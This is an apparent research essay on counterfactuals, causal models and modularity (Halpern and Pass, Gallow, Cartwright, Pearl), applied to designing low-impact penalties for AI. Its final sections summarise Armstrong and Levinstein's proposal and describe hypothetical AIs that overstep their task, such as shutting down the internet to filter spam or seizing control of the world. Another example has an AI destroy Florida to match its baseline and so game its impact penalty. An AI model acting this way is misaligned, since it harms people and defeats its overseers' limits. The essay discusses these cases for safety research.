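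A more practical limit is that the match covers only sentences that set variables to particular values. Halpern gives the example of a candidate who would have won if he had picked a different running mate or spent his campaign money more wisely, which falls outside this language. An intervention has to specify which of these changes to make. "If the robot had not taken the short path" has the same problem when there are several other paths. On Lewis's account, the closeness ordering selects among the alternatives.

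In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) consider extending the causal language so that a counterfactual with "or" in its antecedent is true if at least one way of satisfying the antecedent makes the consequent true. They show that this has odd results. If a robot is standing still but could have gone to the kitchen or the hall, then it is true that it would be in the kitchen if it had not stood still, and also true that it would be in the hall. These cannot both be true in any closest-world structure. Another extension, by R. A. Briggs, makes "if A or A′, then B" true only if B follows from A, from A′ and from both together. Halpern and Pass see no clear justification for that rule either.

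The standard language also excludes suppositions about what people believe, such as what Alice would do if she thought a vaccine was effective, and counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals. Excluding "or" matters little for an impact measure, because a no-op is one particular action. Excluding beliefs matters more, and a designer who wants to include what the staff think about a motionless robot has to add a variable for it.

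### A definition of causation without causal models

Knowing what would have happened is not always enough to determine what caused an outcome. Suppose a robot breaks a vase one second before a tremor that would have broken it anyway. The vase is also broken in the baseline, so the deviation is zero even though the robot broke it.

Halpern and Pass discuss a standard example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Under the "but for" test used in law, A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Suzy's throw fails this test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. An earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl corrects this by holding some variables at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause.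 Billy's throw does not count as a cause in the same way, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle and we can't hold fixed that it missed.

That definition relies on the equations of a causal model. The 2025 definition needs only some account of counterfactuals, and on it A is a cause of B if

1. A and B are both true,
2. there is some true statement C such that if A had been false and C true, B would have been false, and
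3. no strictly weaker statement than A would meet the second condition in its place.

The results depend on which statements can serve as C. If any statement could, every true statement A would satisfy the second condition for every other true statement B. For example, C could be "A is true or B is false." This is true because A is, and if A were false while C remained true, B would have to be false. Halpern and Pass therefore make the permitted statements part of the definition. If C can only be a conjunction of statements giving the values of variables, the new definition agrees with the older one in causal models. For the two to agree in the corresponding closest-world structures too, C must be allowed to include one limited kind of "or" statement.

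Without that addition, the two definitions give different answers about Bob, who runs away from a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. Under the older definition, his running away caused the explosion, since some code would have stopped it. Under the new one, whether it did depends on what Bob would have entered if he had stayed. The new answer seems better for a 100-digit code, but Halpern and Pass think the older answer is arguably right for a one-digit code.

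The definition also works with accounts that allow backtracking. Suppose the closest world where Billy does not throw is one where Suzy does not throw either, because the same background factor influences both of them. The bottle then stays intact, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. If C includes the actual value of the background factor, Suzy still throws, and Billy's throw no longer counts. Halpern and Pass can thus allow or forbid backtracking by choosing what to hold fixed, without changing the definition.

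### Gallow's way of keeping the past and the laws

An intervention resembles one of Lewis's small miracles. Halpern describes it as the result of an action whose cause lies outside the model. Gallow, however, uses causal models to argue that if you had chosen differently, the laws and the past would both have been the same.

On his theory, a counterfactual is true if some correct causal model makes it true after the intervention. A model with a single equation is correct if it meets these conditions:

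- The variables are distinct, which requires at least independent fixability, meaning that every combination of their values is possible.
- The equation continues to hold in all worlds that are "not too different" from ours, for every setting of the variables on its right-hand side.
- None of the variables on the right-hand side influences another.

Suppose you refuse an even one-dollar bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. Let H be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, let B be 1 if you bet and 0 if you don't, and let your winnings in dollars be W = B × H. Your decision does not influence the coin, so when we set B to 1, H stays at 1 and W becomes 1, which means you would have won a dollar if you had bet.

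Gallow treats the bets on a miracle in the same way. One model has variables for your choice, whether a miracle occurs, and your winnings. If your choice does not influence whether a miracle occurs, changing the choice leaves the miracle variable at "no." A second model replaces this variable with one for the initial state of the universe, which also stays the same when you choose differently. Causal decision theory then recommends the sensible bet in both cases.

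Combining the two verdicts would produce a contradiction, since under determinism the same initial state and unbroken laws entail the same choice. But no correct model contains the choice, the miracle and the initial state together, because such a model would include an impossible combination of values. Gallow's theory therefore gives no verdict on whether there would have been either a miracle or a different past if you had chosen differently.

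He defends this gap with an example about control from McKay and Johnson. Suppose you could have flipped a coin but did not. You had no control over whether it failed to land heads, because no choice of yours would have made it land heads. The same goes for tails. But you had control over whether it landed neither way, because flipping it would have ruled that out. You can lack control over each of two facts while having control over their conjunction, and the laws and the initial state might be such a pair.

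The harder task is to show that your choice does not influence whether there is a miracle. If Lewis is right, there is no miracle in the actual world but there is one in the nearby worlds where you choose differently, so the miracle seems to depend on your choice. Gallow replies that we must also consider other worlds where you make your actual choice. On Lewis's view, these contain miracles too, since something in them has to depart from our history. Some nearby worlds therefore contain a miracle even though you choose as you do in ours, so your choice does not determine whether there is one.

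Gallow uses a historical example to explain why he considers those other worlds. Had Jesus not been born, the Defenestration of Prague in 1618 would not have happened. If our own world were the only relevant one in which Jesus was born, his birth would also count as sufficient for the Defenestration. But small differences in how he was born could have changed the following sixteen centuries, so Gallow concludes that we have to consider several ways for the same event to occur.

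### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, finds this reply unconvincing. Gallow says he is relying on intuitive similarity at the time of the choice, but no world resembles ours more than ours does. If closeness means similarity, a world with a miracle at that time should not count alongside the actual one. Gallow's phrase "not too different" leaves room for such worlds, but he does not say how much difference he allows. Schwarz also asks what happens if we describe the choice so precisely that it can occur in only one way. Gallow answers that other parts of the world could still vary, and Schwarz wants an independent reason for letting them vary.

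Schwarz also doubts that the miracle variable is distinct from the act. If the variable records whether the laws hold everywhere and always, the act is part of what it describes. Gallow replied in the comments that he meant only a region of spacetime just before the decision, but Schwarz pointed out that the bet was on any violation at all. The narrower variable may well be distinct from the act, but the bet isn't about it, so Gallow's reply doesn't solve the original problem.

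Gallow conceded part of another objection. Suppose the laws contain a number that could have been 0 or 1, and a variable L records only that the laws have this general form. You decline a bet that some past atrocity never happened. Given the number's actual value, the initial state entails that you decline, but given the other value, it leads to a history where the atrocity never happened and you accept. Every combination of L, the initial state and your choice is therefore possible, so they can appear in the same model. Gallow's conditions then imply that if you had accepted the bet, the atrocity would never have happened. He agreed that a simplification had caused this and proposed restoring a requirement from his 2016 paper that the conditions also hold in the worlds the suppositions lead to. Schwarz finds this strange, since a world with a miracle may have a different causal structure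 from ours.

The most damaging objection is to the gap between the two partial models, since one would expect correct models to fit into a larger one. Gallow answers that this may require new kinds of model that can handle overlapping variables, and that these would be worth developing. But Schwarz notes that changing the choice in any such larger model would have to produce a miracle, a different past or an impossibility, so the theory avoids these results only as long as nobody builds one.

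Schwarz also raises a problem for interventions in general, using an example from Jonathan Bennett. A dam bursts and the water sweeps away the cars on a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died, and there would have been no inquiry into why the cars had vanished. But an intervention that removes the cars at that moment doesn't change the fact that they drove onto the road shortly before, so the model predicts an inquiry. Gallow suggests that the choice of variables carries presuppositions that deal with such cases, but Schwarz does not see how they would help here.

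A designer who sets the robot's position to "nowhere near the vase" at ten o'clock makes the same mistake, because the robot then disappears from the corridor in the baseline. As with the robot carrying a tray, the designer can fix this by making the change a few seconds earlier, in this case to the command sent to the robot's motors.

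## Can one feature of the world be changed alone?

In a model made of equations, an intervention can always change one mechanism and leave the others as they were, because we can cross out one equation and keep the rest. A common objection to counterfactuals is that features of the real world are not independent, so one can't be changed alone. If so, there may be no fact about what would have happened if only the robot's conduct had been different, and a penalty based on it would measure nothing. But "independent" can mean at least four things, and the objection is much stronger for some of them than for others.

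### Four meanings of "independent"

- Statistical independence: learning the value of one variable doesn't change the probabilities for the other.
- Distinctness of definition: the two variables do not describe the same thing, neither describes part of the other, and neither implies the other.
- Independent fixability: every combination of their values is possible.
- Modularity: it is possible to change the mechanism that sets one variable without changing the mechanism that sets the other.

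It can be possible to change one variable without changing another even when the two are statistically dependent. In the model with the tremor and the vase, the robot's path is correlated with the tremor, but setting the path by intervention does not change the probability of a tremor. Statistical independence also doesn't guarantee that one variable can be changed without changing the other. Two fair coins match half the time whichever way the first one lands, so whether they match is statistically independent of the first coin. But turning over the first coin and leaving the second alone always changes whether they match.

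Requiring variables to have distinct definitions rules out dependences that are not causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of writing "Larry". You would not have written the name if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" is part of writing the name, not a cause of it.

Variables can be distinct in this sense even if they can't be set independently. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) discusses a train that can run on the left track or the right track. Neither state is part of the other or implies it, but the train can't be on both tracks at once. The paper suggests instead using variables for whether each track is blocked, since both can be blocked, or neither, or either one alone.

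A system is modular if each of its mechanisms can be changed without changing the others, even if the values of its variables always change together. Suppose one switch controls a lamp and a fan. All four combinations of the lamp and fan being on or off are conceivable, but the switch always changes both. The system is still modular if someone can cut the lamp's wire without touching the fan's.

"Possible" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* distinguishes interventions that set a variable, whether or not anything could bring the change about, from interventions that must be possible in some sense. It favours a lenient sense, which requires only a coherent description of the change and a theory that determines what would follow. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) repeats an example of Woodward's that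 meets this condition. Perhaps nothing could physically double the distance between the Earth and the moon without disturbing something else that affects the tides, but Newtonian mechanics still determines what the moon's effect on the tides would be at twice the distance.

### Variables tied by definition

The clearest failures involve a variable defined in terms of others. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use a hypothetical example about total cholesterol, which combines two components. LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. HDL is high with probability 0.2 and LDL with probability 0.4, independently of each other. This gives four groups of people:

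| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Suppose researchers believe that total cholesterol causes heart disease, and they ask what would happen if everyone's total were medium. They could bring this about with a diet that raises HDL and lowers LDL, which brings the probability of heart disease to 0.1, or with a diet that does the opposite, which brings it to 0.8. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting the total to medium could prevent heart disease or cause it. The rate among people who already have a medium total is about 0.61, but this doesn't show which would happen, because it only reflects how many of them happen to have each combination of HDL and LDL.

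Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers to the researchers' question. One can report the whole range, 0.1 or 0.8; put probabilities on the ways of reaching a medium total and average over them; answer "can't tell"; or give a single figure without mentioning the others, which is misleading. A randomised trial would produce the misleading answer, because it would use a particular diet or drug, and its results would not show that another one would have had a different effect.

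Requiring everything else to stay the same doesn't help. As Dong points out, changing total cholesterol while holding LDL fixed is intervening on HDL. If we hold both LDL and HDL fixed, the total can't change.

Setting total cholesterol can have an ambiguous effect on one disease and a definite effect on another. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 for a low total, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.8 for a high one, whatever the mix of components. Setting the total to medium therefore gives 0.3 however it is done. But high HDL also raises the probability of another disease from 0.2 to 0.9, so the effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on how the total is set. Spirtes and Scheines show that if we wrongly assume there is only one way to set the total, a method of inferring causes from data returns the result that changing total cholesterol has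 no effect on the other disease. Without the assumption, the method returns "can't tell" for that disease but still recovers the correct 0.3 for heart disease.

One reply is that this is a fault in the choice of variables, not in counterfactuals. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, argues that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and proposes criteria for judging them. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* gives two rules:

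- Values of different variables should not be logically related. If one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, a model could set the first to "no" and the second to "yes", which makes no sense.
- Different values of the same variable should exclude one another. In the example where Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, Billy's rock in fact hits just in case Suzy's does not. A model that makes these two values of one variable can't represent both rocks hitting, although both could.

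The first rule excludes a model that contains total cholesterol along with its components. It doesn't help researchers who have never heard of the components, such as the people Dong imagines in the 1950s. Their studies of total cholesterol would give inconsistent results, and one good explanation would be that the variable combines things with different effects. Inconsistent results are only a sign of this problem, though, since badly conducted trials of a good variable can also produce them.

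It is not always best to split a variable into its parts, because broad variables are easier to measure and cover more cases. Dong gives the example of biodiversity, which tends to be higher in more stable ecosystems. Two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently. Among habitats with similar interactions, though, one can still reasonably treat diversity as a cause of stability. This comparison holds the interactions fixed, which is possible because they are not components of diversity.

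People may disagree about how to define a variable. If some think a characteristic consists of A, B and C, and others think it consists of only A and B, they may agree to change it but disagree about whether to change C. Dong's example is race. There is probably no set of genes that all and only the members of a race share, and many people think that race is at least partly a matter of how society treats someone. A narrower variable is sometimes enough. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, notes that one can test the effect of gender on hiring by changing only what the employer believes about the applicant's gender. But Dong warns that a simplified variable may no longer be the one we wanted to know about. For example, an experiment on employers' beliefs doesn't measure how gender affected the applicant's schooling.

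The definitional form of the objection therefore applies to particular variables, not to counterfactuals in general. A designer can still easily run into it. For example, a variable called "mess" might add up the dirty cups and broken glass in an office. Supposing there had been less mess leaves open whether there were fewer dirty cups or less broken glass.

### Mechanisms that cannot be altered separately

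Even with well-chosen variables, it may be impossible to change one mechanism alone. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long pressed this objection. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) distinguishes two versions of the assumption she rejects. The first is that, for each effect, there could be another system with the same laws except that a new law sets that effect to a chosen value. Pearl's interventions rely on this version. The second is that each effect in the actual system already has a cause of its own that affects nothing else except through that effect. Cartwright sees no reason to assume that the first is always true, but she directs most of her argument at the second.

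For simple linear systems, the second version means that the laws have the form

x₁ = u₁
x₂ = a₂₁x₁ + u₂
x₃ = a₃₁x₁ + a₃₂x₂ + u₃

and so on. Each u is the separate cause of one effect, and the u's can vary freely and are statistically independent. To find out how x₁ affects x₃, we change u₁, hold the other u's fixed and watch x₃. Cartwright calls such systems "epistemically convenient", because they are easy to learn about by experiment.

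Her main counterexample is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves forward, which pushes up the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement, but the rack is bolted to the lever, so no separate cause can move the rack alone. Other examples are a bomb that nobody can defuse and a device sealed in a vacuum so that anyone who breaks in to alter one part alters them all. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build such a device or the events inside it would not be causes and effects, and neither seems plausible.

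Daniel Hausman, who defends modularity, replies that effects with a common cause still differ in the conditions they need and in what could disturb them. The bolts, for instance, matter to the rack but not to the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes the object this kind of toaster, not one of the causes operating in it. They are also always in place in toasters built to the design, so they don't vary as a separate cause should. Some bolts may be loose in the toasters a factory actually produces, but faults of different kinds may well occur together. Disturbances also often destroy the connection between cause and effect instead of adding to or subtracting from the result.

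Cartwright also denies that we need modularity to learn about causes or use them. Suppose changing u₁ changes x₁ and also affects the outcome by other routes. Dividing the total change in the outcome by the change in x₁ gives c₁ + A, where c₁ is the effect of x₁ on the outcome and A is the contribution of the other routes. In a modular system A is zero, but we can still find c₁ when A has another value, as long as we know that value. For example, suppose a pill raises a recovery score by 5 points, partly because patients feel cared for. If a dummy pill raises it by 2, the drug itself contributes 3. Medical researchers use dummy pills in this way instead of looking for a way to give the drug without a psychological effect.

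In a later book, which Pearl quotes, Cartwright gives the example of a carburettor. The shape of one chamber determines several relationships between air and fuel, so an engineer who redesigns the chamber to change one of them also changes the others. She adds that anyone who uses Pearl's interventions to plan a policy is answering the wrong question, because a real policy has side effects and we usually want to know what would happen if it were actually put in place.

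Pearl replies that replacing an equation is a symbolic operation, which doesn't require anyone to be able to make the change. His example is two falling objects, whose accelerations are a₁ = g and a₂ = g. Nobody can change gravity for one and not the other. But if you catch the first object, your hand adds a force that cancels gravity, so a₁ becomes 0 while a₂ remains g. You can also set the flow of fuel in a carburettor by adding a regulator, without changing the chamber. Two equations that share a parameter can therefore still be changed separately.

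This seems right about the falling objects, but the toaster is different. Suppose a rigid rod joins the two objects. Catching one now stops both, and a model that has the second still falling at g is wrong. The toaster's rack and lever are joined in the same way, and unbolting them would give us a different toaster. So Pearl's reply works when a new influence can act on one variable directly, but Cartwright's objection works when every such influence also moves the other variable. Pearl accepts that whether a symbolic change corresponds to a physical one is a separate question, to be answered by describing the available interventions.

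He also argues that an intervention nobody can carry out may still be useful in a calculation. Governments can ban cigarette advertising but can't directly stop people from smoking. The effect of smoking on cancer is worth defining anyway, because researchers can often infer it indirectly and then use it to predict what an advertising ban would do. That prediction answers Cartwright's question about policy, provided the model includes the policy's side effects.

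Modularity was also at issue in a long exchange over the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argued that giving up the condition means giving up the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Cartwright (2002) rejected the argument in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*. Hausman and Woodward (2004) restated it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, conceding that her comments had exposed gaps in it but maintaining their central claim. They also questioned whether the condition typically fails when a chancy cause has by-products. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) added that violations of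 the condition would conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. Cartwright (2006) replied in *From metaphysics to method* that their proof is invalid. She also argued that its premise is only that a relationship is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

The dispute is mainly about whether modularity holds for all causal systems, and the toaster is good evidence that it does not. Most uses of counterfactuals need much less. The conditions that Woodward and Hitchcock place on an intervention, as the encyclopedia entry lists them, apply only to a chosen cause X and a chosen outcome Y. The intervention must

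1. be the only thing that determines X,
2. not affect Y by any route that bypasses X,
3. not itself result from anything that affects Y by such a route, and
4. leave the other causes of Y unchanged, except those that lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

Whether an intervention is clean therefore depends on the outcome. Suppose we stop a robot by pulling a plug that also powers a lamp. If the light makes no difference to a vase, this is a clean way to find out how the robot affects the vase, but a poor way to find out how it affects the brightness of the room, because the lamp goes out too. An impact measure that considers many outcomes needs an intervention that is clean for all of them, although the intervention needs to change only the mechanism that issues the robot's commands.

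### Concepts that match no separable piece of physics

Both forms of the objection so far assume that we can say which physical change we have in mind, but often we can't. Someone who says "If it had rained yesterday, the picnic would have been ruined" imagines yesterday with different weather and works out what follows. It is not obvious which physical state of the world that imagined day corresponds to.

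One kind of physical counterfactual is fairly well defined. We take the state of the world at some time, replace one region of atoms with another arrangement, and apply the laws of physics from there. Even this assumes that the laws determine what follows from any arrangement, and that atoms are the right things to rearrange. Suppose we replace the clear air above the picnic with a rain cloud. The picnickers see a cloud appear from nowhere and are more likely to be frightened than annoyed about the sandwiches, which is not what the speaker had in mind. We could insert the cloud when nobody is looking, but that isn't always possible.

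"What if Mr. Smith had won the last election?" is harder. If we change only the final count, officials may discover that it doesn't match the ballots. If we change the ballots, many voters will find that they voted for a man they meant to vote against. To avoid that, we have to change what they thought beforehand, and there are many ways to do so. Perhaps Smith gave a better speech, or his opponent was caught in a scandal. Each version changes something that the speaker probably meant to keep fixed.

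An earlier change makes the resulting events less strange, as it did for the robot carrying a tray. A tiny disturbance in the atmosphere some weeks ago could have led to ordinary rain yesterday, with no startling cloud. But the weather would then have been different on other days and in other places too, whereas a later change would leave more of the past intact. The phrase "if it had rained" could refer to either kind of change.

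Everyday counterfactuals are still meaningful. People use them to apply regularities they have already noticed, such as that rain spoils picnics, and how the rain came about hardly matters for that purpose. The difficulty arises when a program has to turn a counterfactual into one definite state of the world and measure how far the actual state is from it.

A proposed solution is to make the change among our concepts and look for the matching physics afterwards. Let M be a person's picture of the situation, with a value for each concept, such as "rain" for the weather. Let W be the complete physical state. Suppose we know P(M | W), the probability that a given physical state corresponds to a given picture. The method then has three steps:

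1. Choose a prior P(W), which gives the probability of each physical state before we take the picture into account, and use Bayes' rule to obtain P(W | M) = P(M | W)P(W) / P(M).
2. Intervene in the causal model of the concepts, for example by setting the weather to rain, and work out the new picture M′.
3. Use P(W | M′) as the distribution over physical worlds in which it rained.

The method handles the rain cloud well. Clouds that form in the usual way are far more probable under any sensible prior than clouds that appear from nowhere, so the method assigns nearly all the probability to worlds with ordinary rain. It also explains why "if it had rained" has no simple physical definition, since P(M | W) depends on how human brains happen to form concepts. But finding P(M | W) requires matching human concepts to physical reality in general, which is at least as hard as the original problem.

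The prior causes another problem because it fills in everything the picture leaves out. Suppose a closed cupboard holds an intact vase that nobody's picture includes, and the prior gives such vases a 0.5 chance of being broken. If we ask what would have happened had the robot stood still, the method gives a distribution in which the vase is broken with probability 0.5. A penalty that counts a broken vase as a deviation of 1 then has an expected value of 0.5, even if the robot did stand still. Pearl's three-step procedure avoids this by using what we know of the actual case to fix the background factors before changing anything. We could require the worlds in the distribution to resemble ours wherever the supposition makes no difference, but we would then need a way to tell where it makes a difference, or a measure of closeness like Lewis's.

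The election example raises another problem. Suppose Smith was ten points behind in the polls. The intervention sets the result to a win for Smith and leaves the polls unchanged. In the third step, we look for physical worlds that fit both the polls and the win. If the only possible explanations are a large polling error and undetected fraud, and the prior makes fraud twice as likely, Smith won by fraud with probability 2/3. Someone who only wanted to know what Smith would have done about taxes must now consider a Smith who probably stole the election. This happens because the intervention disconnects the result from its causes, but the third step brings causes back in to explain it.

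### The juror who must ignore a fact

The same thing can happen in cases that don't involve physics. At a murder trial, a journalist giving evidence blurts out that the defendant took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he had not. Anyone who took part in the brawl is almost certainly of bad character, which bears on whether the defendant is guilty. A conscientious juror could interpret the instruction in four ways.

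The causal reading sets "took part in the brawl" to false and cuts the arrows that lead into it. But the juror still remembers what the journalist and the judge said about the brawl, and now needs another explanation for it. Suppose an honest mistake would produce such remarks with probability 0.001, and a conspiracy to frame the accused would certainly produce them. Even if the juror initially gives a conspiracy a probability of only 0.001, it rises to about 0.5 once the brawl is ruled out. Since there is little reason to frame a guilty man, the juror now leans towards acquittal. The judge asked the jury to ignore a damaging fact, but the juror has treated the mention of it as evidence of innocence.

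The conspiracy arises because we keep an observation that is an effect of the thing we changed. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals avoids this by recomputing the effects of the change, so without a brawl, the journalist would have had nothing to blurt out.

The same mistake would make an impact measure assign no penalty for any vase the robot broke. In the model with the tremor, suppose the robot has taken the short path and the vase is broken. If we set the robot to stay away but keep the broken vase as an observation, only a tremor can explain the break. The probability of a tremor becomes 1, so the vase is broken in the baseline too, and the penalty is 0 instead of the correct expected value of 0.69.

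The consequences of the supposition also depend on the direction of causation. Suppose the jury has seen the accused's gang tattoo, and everyone in the gang took part in the brawl. If being in the gang led people to join the brawl, then without the brawl he is still a gang member, but one who for some reason stayed at home. If the brawl was an initiation, he would never have become a member, and on Pearl's procedure he would not have the tattoo either. Both versions fit the jury's observations, but the accused's character looks quite different in each.

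Correlations don't settle the matter in general. The encyclopedia entry gives the equations

Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

where U and V stand for other influences. Substituting the first into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The new equation, together with the first, fits exactly the same data. But the original pair implies that an intervention on Y changes Z, and the new pair implies that it doesn't. To choose between them, we need an experiment or knowledge of how the system works. In the trial, someone could simply find out whether the gang holds initiations.

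On the evidential reading, the juror conditions on there having been no brawl and cuts no arrows. This is worse, because the juror now has to explain the causes of the brawl as well as its effects. If everyone in the gang took part and this man did not, he can't be in the gang, and the juror needs another explanation for his tattoo. Perhaps somebody tattoos people in their sleep. If that happens in this town, other strange things may have happened there too, and the accused may once again look innocent.

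The closest-world reading lets the juror give up some observations and imagine a trial in which the journalist said nothing and the accused had no tattoo. The juror knows that this trial didn't take place, but it is easy to imagine and needs no conspiracy. This reading is probably close to what the judge intended. It requires some measure of which worlds are close, and it works better when the juror has to give up fewer observations.

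The juror might instead be an old friend of the accused who watched him plan the brawl for days and has seen his videos of it. Ruling out the brawl would then mean ruling out much of the juror's own life. The closest-model reading replaces the juror's knowledge instead. The friend asks how an ordinary juror who knew none of this would follow the instruction, and reasons as that person would. A palaeontologist has the same difficulty when asked to suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. Most people can suppose this easily, but she knows too much evidence for the true figure of about 66 million. She too can get around this by reasoning as a layperson would.

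Which simpler model the juror should use depends on why someone is asking. If a television presenter gave the figure of 55 million years and the question is what to think of him, she can assume that he checks his facts and ignore the fossils. If the question is whether palaeontologists could have hidden the true date, she has to set aside her own knowledge of how they work. At the trial, the purpose is to give the accused a fair hearing, which makes the conspiracy an absurd conclusion to draw from the judge's instruction. The juror's causal model doesn't represent that purpose, so a program with only that model could not tell which of the four readings the judge meant.

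## Comparing the world with the AI on and the AI off

An AI told to compare the world with one where it did nothing has the juror's problem, because the instruction doesn't specify which such world to use. One solution is to build in a real event that could have kept the AI from acting. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) use the failure of the signal that starts the AI.

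They were concerned with very powerful AIs that have simple goals. An AI whose goal is to filter spam from one account could achieve it by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing forbidden methods, they give the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u represents the goal, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts, like β in the penalised reward. They want u to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach. It might count paperclips up to a thousand and ignore any beyond that. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1, and the AI can get 0 with no penalty by doing nothing. If μ is 100, no plan with R above 0.01 is worth it. Without a limit on u, enough paperclips could outweigh any penalty.

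### The noisy wire

The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. X should be almost certain, since people who build an AI want to use it. R is some measure of the distance between the probabilities of future events given X and given ¬X. The baseline is therefore a world where the AI never runs, which may differ from one where it runs but only takes no-ops.

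Armstrong and Levinstein condition on ¬X instead of intervening to bring it about. They explain in a footnote that they chose ordinary conditional probability for simplicity and that a causal or counterfactual supposition might be preferable. Armstrong later compared the alternatives in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, the source of the juror example.

Conditioning gave a misleading baseline in the model with the tremor because the tremor influenced the robot's path. Nothing like that is supposed to influence the wire. If the gas blocks the signal by chance, a blocked signal is not evidence about anything else, so conditioning gives the same baseline as an intervention.

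However, a blocked signal is so rare that even a weak connection with another event can distort the baseline. Suppose an earthquake has a probability of 0.001 and raises the chance of a blocked signal from one in a million to one in a thousand. The probability of an earthquake given a blocked signal is then about 0.5, so an AI that leaves the city standing would appear to have changed it a great deal.

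People's reactions are a further problem. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the AI failed to start, people would probably question their probability estimates and try again. The baseline would then also contain a working AI. Suppose the AI would cause a disaster whenever it ran, and people would restart it with probability 0.9. The disaster has probability 1 given X and 0.9 given ¬X, a difference of only 0.1.

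*Humans get different counterfactuals*, which their footnote cites, proposes adding an earlier stage that blocks the signal one time in a hundred. People can't tell which stage blocked it. If the gas blocks one signal in a million, people who see a failed start will be about 99.99% sure that the earlier stage was responsible. They have no reason to doubt their whole picture of the world, and a one-in-a-hundred failure is likely enough to plan for, perhaps by committing not to try again immediately. The AI still uses a failure at the second stage as its baseline, but people in that world behave as they would after an ordinary failure. This depends on people keeping the commitment, which they would have a strong incentive to break if the AI had been expensive to build.

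Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest running the AI in a sealed box, to hide whether it is on rather than to confine it. This keeps news of the AI's existence from becoming one of the differences between the two worlds.

### Grouping worlds by many variables

It's no use comparing the probabilities of exact physical worlds. Every such world either contains a running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero given X or zero given ¬X, however the AI behaves. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use coarse-graining, which means sorting worlds into cells and ignoring the differences within each cell. They choose a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds are in the same cell if every variable has the same value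 in both, with continuous quantities divided into ranges. If V is one full list of values, a possible penalty is

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

which is the largest change in the probability of any cell. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only needs to estimate these probabilities.

The proposal is to use millions or even billions of variables, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could set the variables to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to deter it from starting to take control.

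The designer must exclude variables that are too directly connected with X. The AI's own electricity use would reveal whether it was on, but a whole county's use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the usual variation. This rule is similar to independent fixability, since each list of values should be possible whether the AI is on or off. It is difficult to judge which variables to exclude, because everything the AI does is connected with X somehow, and excluding too many would exempt effects that the penalty is meant to catch.

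The variables also have to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that has slightly unbalanced the Earth. Over a billion years, this will shift the planets' orbits by amounts the AI can estimate. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

### The breakfast that swings an election

Some large effects should not count as high impact. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins as a result. They argue that the breakfast still had a low impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

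The penalty gives this result because it uses the AI's predictions. If the AI can't tell how the breakfast will affect the vote, it gives Alice the same chance of winning whether the AI is on or off. If it had worked out that apricots would make her win, the two probabilities would differ and R would rise.

The order of the calculation affects the penalty. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier version of the proposal, specifies that the AI should estimate the two probabilities first and then subtract. Suppose the AI expects that turning it on will move a hurricane, but has no idea where. It then gives each place the same chance of a hurricane with X as with ¬X, so the penalty is small. If it directly estimated how different the two worlds would be, it would expect a large difference.

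Naiff and Goel's restatement of the measure has this problem when the baseline is random. They take the expected value of the largest difference between the features of the actual and baseline states. With ten yes/no features, each decided by a separate fair coin toss in the baseline, at least one will differ with probability 1023/1024 whatever the agent does, so the penalty can't influence its choice.

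Readers of the earlier post argued about whether the approach works in a chaotic world. One imagined an AI whose answer to a mathematical question makes someone sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this and destroys Florida to match the baseline. Another reader replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes, and that in a chaotic system with many random inputs, one more disturbance hardly changes the probabilities of the outcomes. The reply seems right for weather that nobody can forecast, but it weakens as the AI's forecasts improve.

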